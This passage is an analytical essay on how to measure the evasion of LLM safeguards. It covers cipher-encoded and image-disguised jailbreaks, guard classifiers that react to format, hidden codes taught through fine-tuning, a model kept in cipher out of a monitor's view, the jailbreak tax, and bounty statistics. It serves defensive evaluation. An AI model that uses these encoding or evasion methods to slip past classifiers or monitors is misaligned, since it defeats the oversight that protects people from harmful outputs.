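In *Invisible Safety Threat* (2026), researchers trained four models to exchange hidden messages, and a safety classifier labelled every exchange safe as written but more than 90% of them unsafe after decoding. The first label shows only whether the classifier would have stopped the exchange, so an evaluator has to check the decoded text to find out whether it was unsafe. An evaluator who uses the same classifier as both defence and grader, and never decodes the text, will record every attack that gets past the defence as safe.

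The remedy is to decode answers before grading them, as the researchers did in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested whether models would reveal confidential instructions from the company running them. Instead of decoding the answers, they told the grading model to count an encoded copy as a leak and gave it the original instructions for comparison. A grader has no such original when it judges the answer to an open question, so decoding is the safer method for disguised answers of that kind.

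### Requests that the model cannot read

Suppose testers send 100 encoded requests and get five harmful answers. If the model can decode all 100, it complied with 5% of the requests it understood. If it can decode only ten, it complied with half of those, and the attack's 5% success rate mostly reflects the model's failure to decode the rest.

Sahu and colleagues avoid this problem by first giving each model harmless conversion tasks and keeping only the encodings it can handle. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* dropped two of the more secure ciphers from its test set because the model could not write harmful answers in them even after special training. If it had kept them, a system with no defence would have scored perfectly on those ciphers.

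Evaluators can also measure understanding and refusal separately. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five models from 2024 to decipher both harmless and harmful texts, and compared the results:

Δ = Perf(harmless) − Perf(harmful),

where Perf measures how well the model recovers the original text. A low score on both means that the model cannot read the code. A high score on harmless texts with a lower one on harmful texts suggests that it can read the code but holds back. Averaged over four simple codes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 71% of the harmless texts exactly and 46% of the harmful instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered about 1% of each, so its failure to decipher the harmful ones says nothing about its safeguards. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two sets of texts also differ in subject and style.

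Those models are old, and this kind of failure doesn't last. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from newer models and found that Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. An attack that fails because a model can't decode the message can start to work on its successor, even if the developer doesn't change the defences.

### Defences that react to odd formatting

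A defence may also block an encoded request because the text looks strange, without detecting anything harmful in it. A test that uses only harmful requests can't reveal this.

Maskey and colleagues put a perplexity filter, which rejects statistically unusual text, in front of GPT-4o. For one cipher, the filter cut the share of harmful instructions that the system deciphered exactly from 76% to 6%, but it also cut the share of harmless texts deciphered exactly from 90% to 10%, so the first figure alone would overstate the protection. The filter had almost no effect on another simple code, and the system still deciphered 86% of the harmful instructions written in it. The filter was reacting to the form of the text, so an attacker could get past it by choosing a different form.

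A developer may still decide to block a whole format. Few customers send questions in an obscure code, so blocking it can inconvenience very few of them. This is a legitimate defence if the developer describes it accurately, but it gives no reason to expect protection against harmful requests disguised to look normal. To find out whether a defence recognises harmful requests or blocks the whole format, testers need to send harmless requests in the same encoding and report how many it blocks.

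### Separating the errors in "Blind, Not Weak"

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked for all three errors. They tested two small open-weight models that accept images as well as text, each behind one of five input classifiers, or "guards". They disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, five using text and six using images.

One of the text attacks used a standard computer encoding. It almost never succeeded with a guard. But on Qwen2.5-VL, one of the two models, it succeeded only 1% of the time without one, so a guard had almost nothing to prevent on that model.

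To find out why, the researchers measured decoding fidelity by asking each model to restate every disguised request in plain English. A separate grading model compared each restatement with the original, judging only whether the request had survived, not whether it was harmful. Across 2,200 restatements, Qwen2.5-VL preserved the request 41.6% of the time and InternVL3 51.4%. Both scored 0% on the standard encoding. The researchers recovered every encoded request exactly when they decoded it themselves, so the encoding was sound and the models couldn't read it.

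An attack can still succeed when decoding fidelity is low. One attack placed the request inside computer code. The models restated the request correctly only 3% to 4% of the time, yet the attack succeeded on 59% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL without a guard. In the example that Zhang and colleagues examine, the model's restatement described only the programming task around the request, but the model still acted on the request. A low fidelity score is good evidence that a model can't decode a request only when the attack also fails on the undefended model.

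For one of the disguises, Zhang and colleagues used another language model to rewrite the 100 requests. It refused 26 of them, so those test items contained a refusal message instead of an attack and could only count as failures. The researchers kept these items in the results, but calculated that excluding the whole disguise would change the combined success rates by at most six percentage points.

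Their grading rules come from HarmBench, a public test set. One rule counts an answer as harmful only if it is in English or an English speaker could easily recognise it as harmful. That works for attacks that return a plain answer, but unless someone decoded coded answers first, it would lead to the grading error described above, where harmful answers are marked harmless. The researchers added a rule against mistaking a repeated harmful request for a harmful answer, because models often respond to encoded text by repeating it.

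One study tested how guard models react to formatting by giving them the same requests in plain text and inside a code wrapper. The guards blocked 97.4% of the harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% in the wrapper. One guard, LlamaGuard-3, appeared unaffected because it blocked 94% of harmful requests either way. But it also flagged 61% of harmless requests in the wrapper, compared with 10% in plain text, so the gap between its rates for harmful and harmless requests shrank from 84 percentage points to 33.

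In the study's image attacks, WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, blocked exactly 0% of requests in five of the six formats. A weak classifier would have caught a few, so the zero suggests that the guard never received the request. When the researchers had the model transcribe each image and restate the request in plain words, WildGuard blocked 67% to 80% in four of the five formats, an improvement that retraining the guard on more text could not have achieved.

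The transcriptions also exposed the guards to more harmless text. On the image formats, WildGuard went from blocking no harmless requests to blocking 69% when given the raw transcription, while LlamaGuard-3's rate rose by only 9 percentage points. These test requests were designed to look suspicious, so the guards would probably block a smaller share of ordinary users' harmless requests.

Closing one gap did not protect the whole system, because an attacker can try all eleven disguises and needs only one to work. When a request counted as a successful attack if any disguise worked, attacks succeeded on at least 68% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL, whichever guard the researchers combined with transcription and decoding. When the guard also checked the raw transcription, the lowest success rate was 43%, but that system refused 83% of the harmless requests, compared with 26% for the model alone.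 These figures come from small models and from guards that check only requests, so a system that also checks answers could do better.

### Hidden messages in fine-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues exclude steganographic attacks because their method needs a visible message to decode. Readers therefore shouldn't assume that a good result on encoded requests also covers hidden ones. The same applies to a system card, unless the developer states that it tested hidden messages separately.

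Much of the defensive work on hidden messages concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Some companies sell this as a service and screen customers' examples for harmful content. A customer could use examples that look harmless to teach the model a private code, and then make harmful requests in that code. The company can use an unmodified model to check the messages, but that model may not be able to decode them. The fine-tuned model can decode them, but its reports are unreliable because the attacker controls its training.

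*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* uses a probe instead, because the model still has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer. The researchers tested the probe on seven maliciously fine-tuned models, including some that used codes left out of the probe's training, and on models fine-tuned for legitimate purposes. It detected the harmful requests with over 99% accuracy and low to moderate false alarm rates. They did not train it against models that pass information through their choice between harmless phrasings, and leave that test to future work.

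Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) tried to get models to describe what they had learned. They trained a different known behaviour into each of many copies of a model, then trained one small add-on that makes the copies report their behaviours. They applied the add-on to nine models that had been separately trained to answer harmful requests in cipher. A summarising system turned each model's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs on average. The method identified the problem at least once for seven of the nine models.

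The reports described the loss of refusals but never mentioned a cipher. They could therefore alert a company to a suspicious model, but the company would still have to work out how to decode the conversations before grading them.

### The jailbreak tax

Even if the model understands a disguised request and the answer gets through, the answer may be poor. The jailbreak tax is the loss of ability that a jailbreak causes, and researchers usually express it as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

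jailbreak tax = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

Cunningham and colleagues measured this tax for two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, a tax of about 56% and 34% respectively. The formula understates the damage from the first attack. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing alone would score about 25%, only seven points below the model's score under that attack. But attackers can use the attack that reduces accuracy less, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can develop others that preserve more of the model's ability.

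Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, tested this on a larger scale. They collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them using ciphers, from bug bounties, expert red-teamers and published papers. They measured how well five Claude models answered harmless questions from five science tests, mostly in biology, with and without each jailbreak. Because a determined attacker would try different ways of asking, they used ten styles of question and kept the best score for each jailbreak. They did the same for the scores without a jailbreak, so the comparison is fair.

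The average jailbreak tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason longest before answering. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy across the jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
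| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss comes from the cloning test. On the other four tests, it loses only about 3.5% on average. Even with a jailbreak, it scored higher on every test than Haiku 4.5 did without one. The ability that remains matters more for judging risk than the percentage lost.

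Better decoding explains part of the difference between models. In the GPQA transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, success at decoding the question correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793). Tests that need more reasoning also tended to show larger losses, but the researchers call this pattern suggestive because they had only five tests.

A jailbreak that preserves the model's ability is of little use if a classifier blocks it. Zhu and colleagues therefore plotted each jailbreak's tax (the ability the model loses) against its evasion rate (the share of 25 harmful biology requests that Anthropic's deployed classifier did not block) for the three models the classifier protects. Most of the jailbreaks had evasion rates near zero, whatever their tax. Some complex ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but the model lost about a third of its ability when using them. Only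 Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, combined high evasion (92% to 100%) with a tax below 5% on all three models.

The plot combines an evasion rate measured on harmful requests with a tax measured on harmless questions, so the researchers have to assume that a model loses about the same amount of ability on both. An unblocked exchange also counts as evasion even if the model refused or misunderstood the request. With 25 requests, each one changes the rate by four percentage points.

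The low figures for Opus 4.6 also call for caution because a multiple-choice answer only has to end with a letter, whereas someone planning an attack may need long instructions or many steps of work. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved web searches and delegating work to other agents. Under nine jailbreaks, this version lost 40% of its normal score on average, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice tests.

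The 40% is hard to interpret. At first, the model decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could have read. The researchers then told it to stay in cipher, and they decoded its final answers before grading them. It stayed in cipher in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Full compliance might have lowered its score further, while a more skilled attacker might have found a method that lowered it less.

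Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. They say that risk assessments should assume no loss of ability without a test of the particular model, jailbreak and task. The heavier losses on long tasks are a reason to run such tests on long tasks too, because neither the 7.7% nor the 40% can be assumed to hold for an untested combination.

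### A specimen entry for an encoded attack class

The row below shows how a developer could report one encoded class. The figures are invented, and each count is out of 100 requests.

| Attack class | Model and date | Decoding fidelity | Harmful answers, graded as written | Harmful answers, graded after decoding | Evasion | Ability retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a cipher whose key is in the request | Model A with launch safeguards, November 2026 | 82 harmless requests restated correctly | 4 | 61 | 70 harmful and 74 harmless requests not blocked | 88% (66% accuracy, compared with 75% normally) |

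If the developer had published only the grades for the answers as written, the attack would have appeared to succeed 4% of the time instead of 61%. Nine harmful requests got past the safeguards without producing a harmful answer, perhaps because the model refused or misread them. The safeguards blocked 30 harmful requests but also blocked 26 harmless ones in the same cipher, so they were reacting mostly to the format. The date of the test matters because the fidelity score may change with the next model. If that model can read nearly all of these requests, the attack may succeed more often against the same safeguards, and the developer will need to test this class of attack again.

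## What a success rate shows and what finding no attack shows

Two testers can report very different success rates for the same model, even if both decode every answer and check that the model understood every request. The rate depends on what they count as a success, how many tries the attacker gets, and whether the attacker can adapt to the defence. A result of zero depends on the same choices and on how hard people looked for an attack.

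### What the tester counts

The simplest attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Testers can also group attempts by scenario, meaning one task with one harmful goal, and count the scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives both figures for Shade, an automated attacker made by the security firm Gray Swan. Shade tried prompt injection 200 times in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in about 45 of 8,000 attempts (0.56%), and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). The first figure estimates how often a single injection works, and the second estimates how many tasks a persistent attacker could eventually hijack.

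The share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Mythos 5 for the same test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. A few scenarios went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. Anthropic calculated that the rise could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.45). A developer who chose which measure to report after seeing these results could have claimed that security had improved or that it had worsened, although the test established neither.

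Testers also decide which attempts to include in the total. In some of its browser tests, Anthropic counts only the injections that the model viewed, because a model that never opens the page hasn't resisted the attack. In a week-long bounty that Anthropic and Gray Swan ran for the May 2026 card on Claude Opus 4.8, each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, but the success rate covered all attempts. A participant who found a reliable trick could add only one success for each pairing, whereas Shade would have kept using the trick and every success would have counted.

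Success rates also vary by setting. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts when it was writing code and 29.7% when it was using a browser, though the two tests used different attacks. A single average would hide the weak setting, just as an average over attack classes hides a weak class. VentureBeat praised the Opus 4.8 card for separating its results by setting, and said other developers did not do this.

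### How harmful an answer has to be

Cunningham and colleagues grade answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. Language models first list the details that a full answer should contain. An attack succeeds on a question if its answer earns at least half as many points for these details as the unguarded model's answer. If the unguarded model would supply 20 of the details, an answer with nine counts as a failed attack, even though it gives the attacker some of the information. The paper's abstract calls successful answers "comparable in detail" to unguarded ones, and readers might not realise that an answer with half the detail qualifies.

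When Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 old exchanges, they also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point while the model was writing. They note that this may make the success rate look too low, because an attacker could have received useful text before the block.

Automated graders make mistakes too. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack an early version of its classifiers, and a language model graded the answers. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one of the eight questions. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. Only four participants got through all eight questions, so even a few errors could have changed the outcome. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped at the last question.

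### One try, ten tries and a hundred tries

A model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, so an attacker who fails can try again. Evaluators therefore report the chance of at least one success within k tries. The limit on tries is called the attacker's query budget.

For the June 2026 system card, Gray Swan tested models with a fixed set of prompt injections, chosen because they had worked against several models. With one try, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against each of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. With 100 tries, they succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos 5, 6.1% against Mythos Preview and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. The single-try rate therefore doesn't show that a persistent attacker would succeed twice as often against Opus 4.8 as against Mythos 5.

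It is tempting to work out the later figures from the first. If each try had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table compares this formula with measured results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from the July card, whose tests used a newer set of attacks and stopped at 15 tries.

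| Model | Success with 1 try | Measured success with more tries | Success predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% with 100 | 99% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.1% | 4.8% with 100 | 10% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.6% with 100 | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% with 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% with 15 | 38% |

The formula usually predicts too much success, because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack always works in 5 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 95. The attacker then succeeds in 5% of scenarios, whether they get one try at each or a hundred. If every scenario instead had a 5% chance of success on each try, the rate would rise from 5% with one try to 40% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Real models fall between these extremes, and only a test with many tries can show where. Rounding adds further error, since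 a published 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which the formula turns into 5% to 14% with 100 tries.

Even figures for the same model and the same number of tries may not be comparable. The Decoder's figure for Opus 4.5 with 100 tries is 63%, but Anthropic's February 2026 card gives 16.5% for the model without extended thinking. The model had not changed, but by then Anthropic had stopped including attacks in which the user is the attacker and had corrected errors in the benchmark's grading. The card doesn't show how much of the difference each change explains.

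How many tries a real attacker gets depends on the attack. Someone trying to jailbreak a model from a customer account may lose the account after a few dozen blocked requests. Anthropic says its own tests favour the attacker, since real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But it also notes that one prompt injection on a public web page can reach every AI assistant that reads the page. If 100,000 assistants each read it once and have a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect about 100 successes.

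### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test replays old attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the defence. Researchers learned how much this difference matters from image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Many defences against such changes did well in their designers' tests but failed when other people attacked them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives advice on how to test these defences. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the point that attackers typically find ways around defences that used to work. A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though the designers had tried to use adaptive attacks. An evaluation described as adaptive can therefore still use a weak attacker.

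Work on language models has found similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues find that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on one pipeline of safeguards rose from 0% to 71% on highly dangerous requests once the researchers tailored the attack to the pipeline.

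The February 2026 card contains a clear example, because only the attacker changed between tests. Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking, had a 0% attack success rate against an older version of the Shade attacker while operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic and Gray Swan then prepared a stronger version, which succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts and at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, where tasks are more complicated and attackers have fewer advantages, but the original 0% mostly reflected the limits of the older attacker.

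Opus 4.6 also scored 0% in the coding test in that card. By May, Anthropic had concluded that the standard Shade could no longer find successful attacks on its latest coding models, and Gray Swan trained a stronger one. The stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios (57.5%). Anthropic warns readers not to compare the two cards, since the difference between 0% and 57.5% is little evidence of which model is more secure.

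Many tests fall between fixed and adaptive. Gray Swan trains Shade against older models and then uses it on new ones, so it starts with attacks that suit the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models used in training, and Shade's attacks succeeded against it in 36 of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic says that Sonnet's rate isn't directly comparable with the others because of this training. The newer models may do better partly because Shade wasn't trained against them.

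An adaptive test also becomes a fixed one when developers reuse its attacks. For Anthropic's browser test, professional red-teamers devised attacks against Opus 4.7, and the company then replayed those attacks against later models. With the safeguards in use in June, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 25 of 129 scenarios. Anthropic then updated the safeguards, and none of the attacks succeeded. As with OpenAI's regression tests, that result doesn't show whether new attacks would work.

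### The counts behind Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues relied on human attackers, who could adapt as they went. They ran bounty programmes on four systems and published the counts, so readers can check how strong the evidence is. The old system judged requests and answers separately, while the second used a single "exchange classifier" to read them together. In the third, a two-stage system, a classifier that needs little compute checked all traffic and sent suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The final system used a probe for the first stage and a probe combined with a classifier for the second.

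Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight, each scoring at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer. In the results, a universal jailbreak has to get all eight answers at that level, but the paper's introduction requires only that it work on a majority of the questions. By the introduction's definition, a high-risk vulnerability would also count as universal, including the one that testers found in the final system.

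| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0 |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0 |

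The intervals follow from the paper's counts under the Poisson model, though the paper does not report them. The model treats vulnerabilities as rare events that turn up independently and at a constant rate. Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in the old system. If the expected number were 6.9, they would find 13 or more 2.5% of the time. If it were 22.2, they would find 13 or fewer 2.5% of the time. Dividing 6.9 and 22.2 by 695 gives the interval per thousand queries. For the final system's single vulnerability, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.57, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower.

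The observed rate fell by 73% from the old system to the final one, but the intervals overlap a great deal. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. The following calculation is not in the paper either. Testers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the two systems together. The final system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, or 22.2%. If the two systems were equally strong, each vulnerability would have a 22.2% chance of being in the final one. The chance that at most one of the 14 would be there is

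0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.030 + 0.119 ≈ 0.15.

Even if the redesign had no effect, a result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when this figure is below 5%. If the testing had run for twice as many queries and found vulnerabilities at the same rate (two in 396,000 queries), the figure would have been about 5%.

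The evidence for the redesign as a whole looks somewhat better. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same test comparing them with the old system gives about 4.5%. But that comparison treats three different systems as one, and nobody planned it before seeing the results. The exchange classifier also has access to information that the old classifiers lacked, which is a good technical reason to expect improvement. The final system is probably stronger than the old one, but these counts don't show by how much.

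### Why the counts are weaker than they look

The calculations above assume that every query is an independent trial. That is clearly untrue here, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and sent about 114 queries an hour, or roughly one every 30 seconds. Most of those must have been small changes to earlier attempts. A thousand versions of a hopeless idea may provide little more information than ten, and one person may turn a working idea into several vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people found the old system's 13 vulnerabilities, or how many attack classes these represent.

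The total number of queries also depends on which people are counted. Cunningham and colleagues counted only people who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, to exclude those using the programme for other purposes. This is sensible, but a different cut-off would have given a different rate.

The rules also changed between the second and third systems. The top reward rose to $35,000, and participants received the test questions and grading lists. Both changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, or at least more worthwhile to look for. But Cunningham and colleagues reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting an attack that answered six or seven. Queries no longer used up participants' credits. If people then sent more queries for each idea, the rate per query would have fallen even with the same safeguards.

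Four of the eight questions were also new, and the guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that at least the first of these model changes matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Some of the other changes raise the rate and others lower it, and nobody can tell from the counts which had the larger effect. A cleaner comparison would give similar groups of testers the old and new systems at the same time, under the same rules and without telling them which was which.

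### The rule of three

When testers find nothing, the success rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If n attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It relies on ln(1 − p) being very close to −p when p is small.

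In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with the updated safeguards, so the upper limit on the success rate is 3/129, or 2.3% of similar scenarios. Attackers made ten attempts in each scenario, but attempts in the same scenario are not independent, so this limit is safer than the 0.23% obtained by dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts.

The rule of three covers only attempts like those in the test, so failures by one group don't show what another group could do, however many there are. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed. The rule puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts. Willison accepts that developers' training seems to have made such attacks much harder, but he points out that a more sophisticated attacker might get through. He still advises against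 using these systems where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

Finding no universal jailbreak in the final classifier system is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the system improved on the old one. Testers found none in 198,000 queries, so the upper limit under the rule is about 0.015 per thousand queries. The old system's observed rate was 4 in 695,000, or about 0.006 per thousand, which is well below that limit. If the final system had the old rate, testers would expect to find 1.14 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and they would find none about 32% of the time (e^−1.14).

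A test that finds no successful attack can be followed by one that does, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers. In the first bounty, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened an updated version, which blocked fewer harmless requests, to the public for a week in February 2025. Four participants obtained answers to all eight questions, though not until the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal.

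Chance alone could explain the difference between the two results. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. Public testers found one in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype had been as weak as the updated version, testers would still have had about a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The updated version may also have been weaker, or the public testers better.

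### The experts outside the bounty

The same problem appears in the results for the two-stage system. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on the success rate is about one in 190,000 queries. Yet outside experts broke this version with automated tools, according to the paper's footnote.

The footnote limits what the bounty result can support but doesn't contradict it, because the experts were a different group using different methods. The bounty is a reasonable imitation of an individual attacker with a few free weekends, but the experts are a better guide to a well-funded group that can write its own software, and they were able to break the system. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many experts took part, how long they needed or how detailed the resulting answers were, so readers can't compare the two efforts.

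The footnote also makes the final system's result harder to interpret. The bounty on that system involved about a third as many queries as the one that missed the experts' jailbreaks. The final system's probes are an additional defence and may well stop those jailbreaks, but the paper gives no result from outside experts for this system. The acknowledgements list AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI as red-teaming "various versions" of the system, without matching testers to versions. It would be useful for the same experts to attack the final version and report their hours, even if they failed. The need for this became more obvious when an automated attack later got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

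### Hours and money as measures

Because nearly every system breaks eventually, the effort required is often more informative than whether anyone succeeded. But a figure in hours can refer to one successful attacker's time or to the total for everyone who tried. The person who found the high-risk vulnerability in the final system reported spending 30 hours on it, while all participants together spent about 1,736 hours. An attacker with that person's skill might need 30 hours, but someone who hired people like the average participant should expect to pay for many more.

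Cunningham and colleagues describe the 30 hours as the longest minimum discovery time for any of their systems, but testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in that system, so the minimum is just the time that one took. A system with 13 vulnerabilities has 13 chances for one to be found quickly, which makes a low minimum more likely. The average discovery time for the two-stage system was 33 hours. Universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find for the old system. The only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours, but a single case can't show that this is typical.

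Total hours depend on whom the evaluators include. For the public test, Anthropic's figure of 3,700 hours covers the 339 people who answered at least one question. All 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours. The 3,700-hour figure is a fairer measure of skilled effort because most users never got past the first question, although the larger total makes the defence sound tougher.

Test conditions can also make attacks easier than in real life. Participants in the public test learned from the automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as they appear. But the hours measure only the time taken to first discover a jailbreak, and reusing a published one is much faster.

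Measuring an attack's cost in money combines human work and computing in one figure, which matters more as attackers automate. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses this measure. The cost changes with the price of computing and the quality of the tools, so any reported figure needs a date. A bounty's top prize doesn't measure this cost, because a $35,000 prize may go unclaimed either because the jailbreak would cost more than that to find or because the people who could find it for less had better-paid work.

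### What "no universal jailbreak found" can claim

The evidence for the final classifier system supports a fairly narrow claim. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries, bounty participants offered a top reward of $35,000 found no single strategy that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer all eight weapons questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. They did find at least one strategy that made it answer more than five of the questions at that level of detail.

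Finding no universal jailbreak in a test doesn't show that the system has none or that experts can't find one. It also doesn't show that the system would resist attacks on other subjects. AISI found that a model can resist attack in one domain and fail quickly in another.

The result also applies only to the tested version. During their own development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. A developer who changes that software after the bounty may need to repeat at least some of the tests, even if the classifier stays the same.

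## How severe a remaining bypass is

An attack's success rate and the hours testers spent on it don't measure how much harm it could do. In June 2026, a disagreement over the severity of a newly reported bypass took Claude Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. American officials thought the bypass threatened national security, Anthropic thought it was minor, and they had no agreed scale for comparing their judgements.

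### What severity measures

The severity of a bypass is how much harm someone could do with what it unlocks. According to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), risk assessment usually involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. An attack's success rate helps estimate how often the hazard will occur, while severity is mainly about the consequences.

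Suppose one trick always gets a school's quiz assistant to reveal answers that are also in the textbook. Another works once in 50 tries but reveals next week's exam paper. The second trick is much more severe, even though its success rate is much lower.

Breadth (the number of different tasks a bypass works on) is also separate from severity. A jailbreak that makes a model swear on any subject is broad but nearly harmless, while one that exposes a single unknown flaw in banking software could be very damaging. The two are related, though, because an attack with many steps is easier if one jailbreak works for every step.

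The publicity a bypass receives is a poor guide to its severity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. However, the bypass that led the US government to act against a model was allegedly narrow.

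### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

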